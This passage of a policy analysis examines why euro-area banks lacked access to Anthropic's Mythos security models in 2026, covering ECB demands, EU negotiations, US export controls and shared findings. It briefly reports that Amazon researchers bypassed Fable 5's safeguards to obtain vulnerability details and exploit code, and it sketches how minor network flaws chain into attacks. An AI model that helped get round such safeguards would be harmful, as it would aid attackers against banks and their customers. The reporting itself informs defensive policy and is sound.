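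The contrast with the US Federal Reserve is less clear. Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, called the same day for "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" on banks' lower-risk uses of AI. According to Canepa, her speech focused on enabling innovation rather than responding to cyber threats, although she also stressed governance, controls and risk management. A supervisor could consistently relax its rules on banks' customer-service chatbots while insisting that banks patch their software faster. The Federal Reserve and the US Treasury had also already called in bank chief executives to discuss the cyber threat, as The Next Web reported in May.

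The largest US banks had the model and were already repairing what it found, so their supervisor had less need to tell them to start repairs. British banks were in much the same position as euro-area banks, so the Bank of England is the more useful comparison.

### Repairing flaws that banks cannot see

Critics have objected that the ECB was asking banks to do something they could not. The Next Web wrote that European lenders had to "defend against threats they cannot fully see", while their regulator told them to fix problems that only a tool they were barred from using would reveal. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* pointed out that DORA gives banks no right to use such a tool, and that the ECB was pressing them "without holding the lever it asks them to activate".

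ActuIA is right about DORA, but the ECB did not ask banks to run Mythos. Much of what it asked for concerns flaws that banks can see without it. When a software company publishes a patch, every customer learns that there is a flaw to fix, whichever tool found it. Banks also know about the weaknesses that supervisors have reported to them. In the annual review that found deficiencies at most lenders, nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to Walker. Most banks therefore had weaknesses to fix even without new discoveries.

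Other measures protect against flaws that nobody has found. Suppose the bank in the earlier example doesn't know that its website has two vulnerabilities. It can still limit which internal machines the website's server can contact, and raise an alarm when the server tries to reach one it doesn't normally use. An attacker who exploits both flaws would then reach much less, and the bank might notice the attempt. But the website must show customers their accounts, so some connection to the account records has to stay open, and an attacker may find a way to misuse it.

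The objection is strongest for flaws in a bank's own code and set-up, which other companies' patches do not fix and US banks are unlikely to come across. If Mythos is much better at finding these than the available tools, a euro-area bank will miss the kind of flaws that a US bank would find in its own systems. The size of that disadvantage depends on how good the other tools are, which the ECB did not try to estimate in the interview or the letter.

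The ECB's position holds even if the disadvantage is large. A bank can be worse off without Mythos and still have no excuse for leaving known flaws unrepaired, and Elderson accepted both points when he called the lack of access unfortunate. The case is harder if an attacker breaks into a bank through a flaw that only Mythos could realistically have found, because the bank could fairly say it had done everything the ECB asked. Neither Elderson in his interview nor Buch in her letter explained how the ECB would judge that bank.

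## The case for giving European banks and authorities direct access

The ECB told banks how to manage without Mythos Preview, but other European officials wanted them to have it. Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, raised the matter on 21 April in a Rome speech on AI and the economy, *Already here, not yet everywhere* (2026). He said authorities had to prevent misuse of the model, but "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Balazs Koranyi of Reuters reported this as a call for all institutions to have access, but Nagel had limited it to "relevant" institutions, without saying which those were.

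Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, said in an interview that the European Commission and European governments should officially ask Anthropic, "or rather the United States", to share the technology. Reinhard Becker of Reuters published the interview on 29 April, a week after sources told Reuters that European banks would get the model soon. Theurer evidently did not want to rely on that, and he seems to have thought the decision was as much the US government's as Anthropic's.

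Euro-area finance ministers took up the demand at a Eurogroup meeting on 4 May. Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, said Europe had to "ensure our companies have access to these models", according to Bloomberg's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026). People familiar with the discussion said ministers also asked for more reliable information, because officials were judging the risk on rumours. Lagarde made a similar complaint that month about the ECB's disadvantage, since it was trying to study attacks by a model it could not use. A good briefing from Anthropic might have satisfied officials who lacked facts, but it would not have shown any bank the flaws in its own systems.

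### What euro-area banks said

Banks were milder in public than the officials speaking for them. Christian Sewing, head of Deutsche Bank and the Association of German Banks, said on 20 April that the model was not setting off alarm bells. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, by Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, quotes him as saying "Everyone is trying to gain access", but reports that he thought it right to limit access for now. Bloomberg's *German Banks Aren’t Panicking Over Mythos AI Threat, Sewing Says* (2026) reports that his association had set up a working group to advise banks, especially smaller ones, on possible defences. The Dutch bank ING told S&P Global only that it was "closely monitoring" the market.

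Marc Camus, chief information officer of BNP Paribas, said on 26 May that there was "a lot of noise" about which banks could use Mythos. He was concerned with how many vulnerabilities would come to light at once and how quickly the bank would have to deal with them, according to Mathieu Rosemain of Reuters. If a bank is already struggling to install patches, a tool that finds more flaws will add to its repairs before it makes the bank safer. But Camus was speaking at a press conference with Mistral, BNP's French AI partner, so he had a commercial reason to play down the lack of access to an American model.

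European banks appear to be more worried in private. Rosemain reported that they had voiced concern about lagging behind US lenders, and Payment Expert (2026) wrote that they feared having less insight into their defences than US firms. Neither named a bank that had said so. A public complaint could alarm a bank's customers and irritate the company it hopes to get the model from, so it is hard to tell whether Sewing and Camus were as calm as they sounded.

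### Testing a bank's own systems

The best argument for access is that results shared by another bank describe that bank's systems rather than the recipient's. Theurer said the banks he had met were acutely aware of the threat, but without the model they could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying".

In the earlier website example, a US bank might report that the model had combined the two flaws, and a euro-area bank could then search its own site for the same pair. But its site might contain different flaws, in code that no US bank has seen, and the report would not identify them. Nor would the report let the bank run the model after making repairs to check that the attack no longer worked.

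Supervisors would also benefit from running the model. They could have it attack a copy of a typical bank network, with and without internal barriers, and compare how far it got each time. That would help them decide which defences to demand first.

In *AI’s Cyber Threat Demands a European Response* (2026), Ignazio Angeloni, an economist and former member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, considered access necessary. He was sceptical of Anthropic's motives, noting that a software company that calls its product dangerous is also advertising that it works, but he found the alarm justified. He argued that nothing reveals a system's weaknesses better than a hacker, whether human or software.

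However, a bank can benefit from the model without operating it. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, wanted European companies "to have possibilities for this cyber resiliency testing", and Bloomberg's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws* (2026) describes his talks with Anthropic about such testing. Anthropic, or a security firm that already had the model, could in principle have scanned a bank's systems and given it the results. The bank would have to show outsiders its code and wait its turn, but banks already hire outside specialists to attack their systems in tests. Theurer's argument shows that somebody needs to run the model on each bank's systems, but not that each bank needs its own access.

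Wider access also makes theft and misuse more likely, because each new organisation adds people and machines that an intruder could exploit. Dombrovskis himself gave this risk as the reason for the tight controls on the model, and Angeloni warned that wider circulation increased the risk of the software falling into the wrong hands. Glasswing partners pay for each use of the model, so a bank would probably not hold a copy that a thief could take. But an intruder could take over an employee's account and direct the model at another company, or steal the bank's list of unrepaired flaws.

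The misuse objection is stronger if more banks get access. About 50 organisations had the model in April, so ten large euro-area banks would have added a moderate number of users, and there is no obvious reason to think BNP Paribas would guard its account less carefully than Morgan Stanley. Giving the model to thousands of small banks would be much riskier. Anthropic's decision in June to add about 150 organisations suggests that it thought it could manage the risk with partners it had chosen and checked. The risk of misuse therefore justifies choosing banks carefully, but it is a weak reason to exclude every bank in the euro area.

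### Competition between banks

Nagel's own argument was about competition. A bank that finds the flaws in its systems first can repair them before they cause an expensive outage or theft. It can also tell large customers that it has tested its systems with the best tool available. According to Sims and colleagues, some banks without the model asked whether JPMorganChase had gained an advantage, and a source expected the matter to be raised with the US Treasury. JPMorganChase declined to comment.

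The chief executives of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley told investors in April that their banks had the model. S&P Global reports that executives at Bank of New York Mellon also confirmed access on an earnings call, which would bring the number of large US banks with the model to at least six.

There is no evidence that any bank has won customers or saved money because of its access. Any advantage might also be brief. Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, told analysts to expect "other competitive products". Most US banks also lacked the model, so the distortion favoured a few very large banks over all the others. Giving the model to Deutsche Bank and BNP Paribas would have put them level with JPMorganChase but further ahead of small savings banks. To remove the distortion altogether, Anthropic would have had to supply small banks too, where the risk of misuse is greatest.

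Competition was also a poor argument to put to the US government, which had little reason to give up an advantage its own banks held. Cuerpo made a better argument on 22 May, saying that damage to banks in Britain, Canada or Europe could spread to the United States because the financial system is interconnected (Basteiro, 2026, *Spain says EU talks with Anthropic over Mythos concerns are stalled*). The 2023 ransomware attack on a US subsidiary of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China supports his argument, since it disrupted the market for US government debt. On this view, US banks benefit when their European rivals are hard to attack, even if they lose a small commercial advantage.

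### Dependence on a foreign company or government

Some officials saw dependence itself as a danger, whatever its short-term effects on security or competition. Theurer warned that companies might come to depend on help from the state to get such technology. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, the Eurogroup's president, said in May that AI needed international rules "at a moment when multilateralism is challenged". In July, he told reporters that AI, competitiveness and geopolitics were no longer separate areas of policy (Pierrakakis, 2026, *Remarks by Kyriakos Pierrakakis following the Eurogroup meeting of 9 July 2026*).

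The June suspension made this worry more concrete. A foreign bank that had reorganised its repairs around one of the suspended models could have suddenly lost its main tool through no fault of its own.

But direct access to Mythos would not have reduced Europe's dependence on Anthropic or the US government, and would probably have increased it, because banks would have built their procedures around a model that others could withdraw. Concern about dependence is a reason to seek a guaranteed supply or several suppliers. It is not a reason to refuse Mythos, since a bank could use the model while it was available and keep other tools ready.

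At the May meeting, Cuerpo urged ministers to consider using laws such as the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to guarantee access. The Commission seemed to agree, at least about its own access. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, the Commission would ensure its own access to Mythos if needed, IAPP reports.

Those powers let the Commission examine a model and check whether its developer is following the law, but they do not oblige the developer to supply the model to banks. The AI Act also could not cancel an American export order. If the two conflicted, Anthropic would have to break either EU or American rules, and it might well choose to keep the model out of Europe.

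### The Commission's talks with Anthropic

By 4 May Commission officials had met Anthropic. Dombrovskis told reporters that the company had briefed them on technical details of the model's abilities and risks, and that the Commission was assessing what these meant for EU policy and law (Brice and Strupczewski, 2026, *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says*). Bloomberg had reported that the White House opposed giving more organisations access to the model, so Anthropic may not have been free to grant it.

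On 6 May the European Parliament questioned officials from the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about Mythos. Anthropic did not attend, citing the short notice of the invitation. Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* quotes the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak calling Anthropic's absence "extremely worrying". On 22 May, when finance ministers met again in Nicosia, Cuerpo said there had been "limited progress" in the talks.

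A week later, on 29 May, Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that over the following weekend the company told the Commission that ENISA, an EU agency, could join Project Glasswing. Dombrovskis had also wanted tests for companies and banks, but there is no public sign that Anthropic agreed to those.

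An ENISA official told reporters that the agency did not have active access to the model, although some coverage treated the offer as if it did. CPO Magazine counted ENISA among the 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June, and Angeloni listed the European Union among the recipients. A source told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree on terms for "secure access". According to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cites the Financial Times, one open point was how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model. A bank would face the same question before it let the model read its code.

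ENISA and Anthropic were still negotiating when the US directive arrived. They met again on 18 June, after at least four earlier discussions, according to Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls*. The next day, Constantin reported that ENISA was among those cut off. The agency probably lost only an offer of access, since it had no working access in early June and was still negotiating the terms, although it may have received the model for a few days before the directive.

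ENISA finally got access in September, to a newer model than Mythos Preview. Regnier confirmed on 10 September that the agency had Mythos 5 and was testing it. According to Techzine, it did not get the still newer Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency already had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6-Astra.

Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The Commission's new enforcement powers had taken effect the month before and may have helped, but nothing indicates that the Commission used or threatened to use them. The US government had also begun to allow wider access over the summer, which may explain the timing just as well.

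### Why ENISA's access does not let a bank scan its own code

ENISA's access lets its own staff use the model. To look for flaws in a bank's payment program, they would need the program's source code, or at least a working copy, and details of the bank's setup. They would also need a safe place to run attacks, because a test on the live system could interrupt payments. All of this belongs to the bank or its suppliers, and a supplier's contract may forbid the bank from sharing code. ENISA does not supervise banks and cannot order them to provide any of it.

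If a bank volunteered for a scan, ENISA's specialists would have to check the model's reports, discard the mistaken ones and return the rest without letting them leak. The bank would then make repairs and ask for another scan. There are more than a hundred significant banks, and hospitals, power companies and public authorities need help too, so the agency could do this for only a few. Holding details of unrepaired flaws at several banks would also make ENISA a very attractive target for attackers.

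ENISA can still help banks in other ways. It can scan open-source components that many banks use and report flaws to their maintainers, so that every bank gets the patch. It can also measure how well the model attacks common kinds of defence and tell supervisors the results. That would address the finance ministers' complaint about rumours, but not Theurer's complaint that banks could not test their own systems.

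Angeloni's proposal comes closer to addressing Theurer's complaint. He wanted the ECB to run a one-off check of banks' defences, with a short deadline and outside technical help, "if possible from Anthropic itself". Banks would share the solutions they developed, and the results would count in the annual review that helps set their capital requirements. Unlike ENISA, the ECB can inspect the systems of the banks it supervises, but it would still need someone with access to the model and enough specialists to use it. Linking the results to capital requirements could also discourage banks from disclosing serious flaws, because each one might increase the capital they have to hold.

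## The case for restricted release, and the US government's part in it

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair widely used software before attackers had a similar model. This aim explains why it began with companies such as Microsoft and Cisco, but not why Goldman Sachs got the model before BNP Paribas. Anthropic does not appear to have publicly explained that difference. There is no sign that the US government picked the first banks, but it objected when Anthropic wanted to add more organisations, and it still had a say in some access decisions in the autumn.

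### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's reasoning starts from the fact that the model's skill can help both attackers and defenders. In April Anthropic described a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw had been there for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The developers patched it. If Anthropic had shelved the model, the flaw would probably still be there for someone else's model to find.

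Releasing the model to everyone would have required safeguards against misuse. These are hard to build because a bank employee testing the bank's website and a criminal attacking it may type the same request. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards, and it repeated this on 2 June. Yet on 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards it called "robust enough for a general release". Reuters had reported on 2 June that the company was aiming for such a release within weeks, so the safeguards were presumably almost finished by then. The lack of safeguards was a good reason to restrict the model in April, but that reason did not last long.

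Euro-area banks could buy Fable 5, but this did little to close the access gap because the model's safeguards blocked much of the work that US banks were doing with Mythos Preview. The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers also block requests that could be either defensive or hostile, such as those to find vulnerabilities.

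Anthropic also expected the head start to be short. On 2 June it predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Some early evidence supported this. OpenAI had already given British banks its own security model, and DW reported around the end of June that OpenAI had been asked to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. But a second restricted model does not give attackers the same skill, so it confirms only part of the prediction.

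If defenders have only a few months, it makes sense to start with software that many others depend on. The same deadline is also a reason to give everyone else access quickly, because a bank that gets the model after attackers have something similar has had no head start.

Despite the restriction, a few members of a private online forum obtained access without permission on the day of the April announcement, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It is unclear how they did it or what they used the model for.

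### The expansion of 2 June

When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, it explained its choice more fully than it had in April. It said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new members were companies or non-profits whose code other organisations rely on. A spokesperson told Reuters that the group also included government organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO was among them.

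The announcement did not list the security requirements for new members, so excluded banks could not tell from it whether they would have met them.

The 100 million figure favours suppliers over banks. Even a bank that served everyone in Germany would have fewer than 100 million customers. A bank could still reach the figure if its failure disrupted payments elsewhere, and Anthropic applied the estimate only to "most partners". Euroclear and SWIFT, the two euro-area financial companies reported to be getting access that week, fit the criterion well because so many banks depend on them.

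Anthropic thought 200 organisations were too few. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and it planned to extend the programme further in the United States and abroad.

### How repairs to shared software help other banks

A bank can benefit from Mythos Preview without having access to it. For example, the model found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The library helps a device check a website's certificate, which is digital proof of the site's identity. Anthropic reported that the model had built an exploit to forge certificates, which an attacker could have used to make a fake bank website look genuine to customers. The flaw was in software on other people's devices, so a bank could have scanned all of its own code without finding it. Once the developers had patched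 wolfSSL, any device that installed the update was protected, whichever bank its owner used.

Glasswing partners also fixed flaws in their own products. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. A euro-area bank that uses these products gets the fixes through normal updates.

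By 22 May, though, maintainers had fixed few of the flaws found in open-source software. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 as high or critical. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or about one in seven.

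Many of these reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so the share was bound to rise. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Adding more banks to Glasswing would not have helped them and might have brought them more reports.

Other benefits stayed with the banks that had the model, because software patches could not pass them on. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

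### Why large US banks came first

Anthropic's argument explains its choice of software makers much better than its choice of banks. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley do not maintain an operating system or a browser that the rest of the world runs. Repairing their own code benefits others mostly indirectly, by making the banks less likely to disrupt their trading partners. The same is true of BNP Paribas, which has more assets than either.

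JPMorganChase's inclusion is easier to justify. It is the largest US bank, and a programme meant to test how the model worked in banking needed at least one bank. That would not explain why Anthropic then added at least four more US banks before any from the euro area.

Anthropic's remarks about national security don't explain why euro-area banks lack access either. In April Anthropic said that models like Mythos Preview could "empower adversaries of the United States and its allies". Most euro-area countries are US allies, so this is a reason to protect their banks too. Security checks might explain a delay of a few weeks, but it is hard to believe that every large euro-area bank had weaker controls than every US bank that Anthropic accepted.

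Practical reasons are more plausible. Anthropic was already discussing the model with US officials, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had warned bank chief executives about it. A US bank that sought access in April was therefore approaching a company in its own country, and its government had encouraged it to prepare. This explanation is a guess, since neither Anthropic nor the banks have described how the selection worked.

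Anthropic does not seem to have meant to exclude Europeans for long, given the April plan that Azhar and colleagues reported. Anthropic may thus have chosen the order of access, while the length of the delay depended at least partly on the US government.

### Washington's objection in April

In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web reported this, citing the Wall Street Journal and an anonymous official who spoke to Bloomberg. The administration feared misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work with the model. The National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, was one of the model's users. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider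 access* names David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, among the officials who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors.

Anthropic disputed the second point. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was talking to the government about "bringing additional parties in". This was the closest Anthropic came to explaining the delay, and it implies that the company did not think it could add partners without talking to the government first.

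The objection came about a week after Reuters' sources said that European banks would soon have the model. The timing fits Andrew Bailey's remark that the process with the US administration was holding up British banks. However, the names of the 70 companies are not public, so they may not have included any banks. The reported objection also concerned the number of users and the risk of misuse, not the users' nationality. Washington probably delayed access for European banks, but there is no evidence that it rejected any particular bank.

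Anthropic added about twice the number of organisations that the White House had opposed adding five weeks earlier. The company said this followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with the US government and others. Hours after the announcement, the administration signed an executive order on AI security that CyberScoop described as scaled back. It is unclear whether officials changed their minds about computing power or had agreed to a different list of partners.

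### The export controls of June

On 9 June Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that AI companies had gained power over cybersecurity because they helped decide which defenders could use the best models. The US government overruled one of these companies on 12 June.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that it came from the Commerce Department. The order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A bank in New York would have had to keep its French engineers from using both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched them off for everyone.

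A report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner through its cloud business, led to the order. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that conversations between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and officials prompted the order. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

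The problem was therefore in the safeguards of a model on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, and Anthropic had given it only to a small number of trusted partners. The order treated the two models alike, and it sorted users by nationality instead of by how well they protected their access. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, though an official might argue that foreign users are harder to investigate or punish.

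In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear process set out in law and based on technical facts. It said this order met neither condition. Its complaint partly resembles that of the excluded banks, which also faced a decision they could not examine or appeal.

Anthropic said that the order did not affect its other models, so every Glasswing partner should have kept Mythos Preview. But Constantin reported that only some early users, such as Cisco, did. One possible explanation is that Anthropic had let users of Mythos Preview switch to Mythos 5 on 9 June, and those that had fully switched lost access to Mythos 5 three days later. Anthropic may also have suspended Mythos Preview for foreign partners as a precaution, which would fit what happened to ENISA and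 the Japanese institutions. Anthropic has confirmed neither explanation.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a "small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", according to the company's statement in Fortune (2026). Anthropic later described them as US organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised to give US officials earlier access to important new models and to share information about attempts to bypass its safeguards.

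Foreign partners did not immediately get Mythos 5 when the controls were lifted. As of 30 June, Anthropic had reported restored access only for US organisations that the government had approved, and it was still coordinating with the government on access for other domestic and international organisations. The government's legal control of the newer models had lasted 18 days. Anthropic's announcements show that the government's informal influence began before that period and continued after it, but not whether officials could veto a partner.

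### From Mythos 5 scans to applications for Mythos 5.2

In August Anthropic began offering some of the model's results without access to the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could use Mythos 5 to scan their code through a product called Claude Security. Customers select the code to scan and receive a list of vulnerabilities with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but they cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic reasoned that misuse is much less likely when users receive only specific outputs.

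The announcement did not limit the scans to US customers. A euro-area bank on that plan could apparently have scanned its own code from 21 August, if it was willing to let Anthropic's system read the code. The scan would not show whether an attacker could combine the flaws with mistakes in the bank's network setup. Still, it offered much of what European officials had requested in the spring. Anthropic might have reduced the access gap sooner by offering banks such scans then.

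Direct access began to require a formal application in the autumn. Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October. When it released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it invited security organisations to apply through the program, in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access.

| Level | Main permitted work | User limit | Target for a decision |
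|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents; checking and ranking vulnerabilities | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks; writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical infrastructure, such as systems for transfers between banks | 25 | None |

All applicants must verify their identity and describe their security work. For Defense Access, an organisation must also confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that, at least every seven days, it replaces the keys its programs use to reach the model. The login and key rules become stricter on 15 December.

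A bank that wants to test whether its flaws can be combined into an attack, as in the earlier website example, would need Red Team Access. It would have to name its testing team, show that the team is qualified and confirm that someone responsible for the systems authorises each test. It would also have to run background checks and provide proof of its security programme. Operators of critical infrastructure can cite a security obligation that applies to their sector as part of that proof, so a euro-area bank could perhaps cite DORA. If the bank relies on an outside testing firm, the firm has to apply.

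Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems, and using the model for clients requires separate permission. Anthropic normally keeps users' data for 30 days to watch for misuse, which may worry banks that send it source code. Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Price is less of an obstacle than before, since Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

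These requirements concern an applicant's identity, work and security, and do not favour US banks for the first two levels. But Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move to that level under the new programme, so US banks still in Glasswing should get it. A euro-area bank would have to pass the joint review. Anthropic says most critical infrastructure organisations working on defence do not need Specialized Access. This difference in access would matter most to a euro-area institution that tests the systems banks use to pay each other.

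## Can shared findings replace access?

Large US banks have run Mythos Preview on their systems. One person with knowledge of the results told Reuters, for a 12 May report, that the model was finding several hundred to thousands of vulnerabilities ranked low to moderate. It is unclear whether that figure covers one bank or all of them. Several sources said the model was expert at chaining such flaws into a high-risk one, so the banks could not put off fixing them.

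In some cases, banks were patching flaws within days when they might previously have left them for weeks. Two people said this could force banks to take systems offline more often. The results also put pressure on banks to replace old software that its makers no longer supported or would soon stop supporting.

These accounts come from a few anonymous people, and Anthropic declined to comment on the banks' results. A senior bank regulator gave them some outside support, telling Reuters that the model had been as powerful as anticipated. On 22 May Anthropic reported that most Glasswing partners had each found hundreds of high or critical vulnerabilities in their own software, which sounds worse than what the banks found. The difference may be because most partners make software, or because Reuters' source was describing only the flaws that created the most work.

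Reuters' sources did not say what proportion of the flaws were in software that other banks also use. That proportion largely determines how much a euro-area bank could gain from hearing about the flaws.

### What US banks passed on

Several of Reuters' sources said the larger US banks were helping to inform smaller banks without access to the model, so that the smaller banks could prepare their systems. One person said the big banks had been sharing data on their findings. That could mean details of specific vulnerabilities, or only their number and type.

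Small US banks are well suited to this sort of sharing because they usually buy their main systems from a few suppliers, so a flaw in one widely sold product may affect hundreds of them. A large euro-area bank writes more of its own software, so a warning about one such product would cover less of what it runs. But it also has more specialists who can use a general lesson to search its own systems.

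Canepa reported in *ECB tells banks to invest more to get a grip on AI* that at least one US bank also briefed euro-area banks at the ECB's meeting on 26 May. Some information went through public authorities instead. The Next Web reported that Anthropic briefed the Financial Stability Board, where central banks and regulators from the major economies coordinate, on what Mythos had been finding. The ECB is a member of the board. British banks, which also lacked the model, received a briefing on it in May.

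### Three findings at two banks

Whether shared findings can replace access depends largely on where a flaw is. In an invented example, a New York bank has Mythos Preview and a Frankfurt bank does not. On 20 April, the New York bank uses the model and gets three findings.

One flaw is in an open-source library that opens documents that customers upload. A specially made file lets an attacker run commands on the bank's server. The Frankfurt bank uses the same library.

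Another flaw is in a program that the New York bank wrote itself. Large transfers need a second employee's approval, but the program will accept an approval meant for a different transfer.

The last is a chain of minor configuration errors. Any office computer can reach a test server that stores a password in readable form. The same password opens a backup system that holds the account records. An intruder who controls one employee's laptop can therefore get to those records.

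| Finding | What the New York bank can pass on | To whom, and when | What the Frankfurt bank still has to discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library flaw | The full finding | The library's maintainers at once; other users normally once a patch exists | Which of its systems contain the library |
| Approval flaw | The type of mistake | Other banks, after repairing its own program | Whether its own program has this mistake or a different one |
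| Password chain | The kinds of error that combined | Other banks, after correcting the errors | Which small errors it has, and which of them connect |

If the library's maintainers take two weeks, the average Anthropic reported for serious flaws in May, the patch comes out on 4 May, and the Frankfurt bank can get it the same day as everyone else. It then has to find every copy of the library, including those inside products it has bought, and install the patch before attackers work out the flaw. It doesn't need Mythos for any of this. The New York bank's advantage is that it can switch off document uploads during the two weeks before the patch, while the Frankfurt bank doesn't know to do so. A private warning would remove that advantage, but any recipient could leak the flaw before it is patched.

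No outside party maintains the program with the approval flaw, and the New York bank's patch is useless to anyone else. Once the bank has installed it, it can advise other banks to check that each approval belongs to one particular transfer. The Frankfurt bank's programmers can then look for that mistake in their own program. But their program might handle this correctly and still let an employee change the amount after a colleague has approved it. They wouldn't learn of that flaw from the New York bank's advice, so somebody has to examine the Frankfurt program itself. If both banks had bought the program from the same supplier, the supplier could have patched it for both.

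The password chain involves no faulty software, so there is nothing to patch. The exact finding is a route through the New York bank's network, which would help a thief but not the Frankfurt bank. The general lesson is to search test servers for stored passwords and check where else they work. That is worth doing, but the dangerous route through the Frankfurt bank's network may depend on quite different errors.

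Finding minor flaws that an attacker could combine is difficult by hand because there are so many possible combinations. A bank with 1,000 minor flaws has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. Most of these would be no use to an attacker, for example because the machines aren't connected, but a bank can't tell from another bank's results which ones would work.

The Frankfurt bank can partly get round this by correcting the minor errors it already knows about. A chain usually fails once one of its errors is fixed, so these corrections may break chains that nobody has found. Elderson gave much the same advice in May, and the US banks' experience supports it. The advice doesn't help with errors the bank has never noticed.

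### Anthropic's rules on sharing

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that partners would share information with each other where they could, but it did not say whether they could share it with outsiders. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that findings at first stayed inside the programme and went to Anthropic. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) goes further and reports that Anthropic barred partners from sharing them.

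Anthropic's account is milder. Babu, in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, quotes a spokesperson who said there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). According to the spokesperson, partners had asked for the confidentiality protections in the agreements they signed, because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them. These accounts can all be true, since a clause that partners requested could still have stopped them from warning outsiders.

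In the week of 11 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their membership and share findings, best practices, tools or code at their own discretion. It said recipients could include security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. Partners still had to follow the norms of responsible disclosure, which mainly means giving software maintainers time to fix a flaw before the details spread.

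Those terms, as Babu reports them, do not exclude foreign banks, so by the time of the ECB's meeting Anthropic's rules were no longer a good reason for a US bank to tell its European rivals nothing. The large US banks had apparently begun informing smaller ones by 12 May, either within days of getting permission or before it. If they started before, they may have shared only general lessons that the agreements did not cover.

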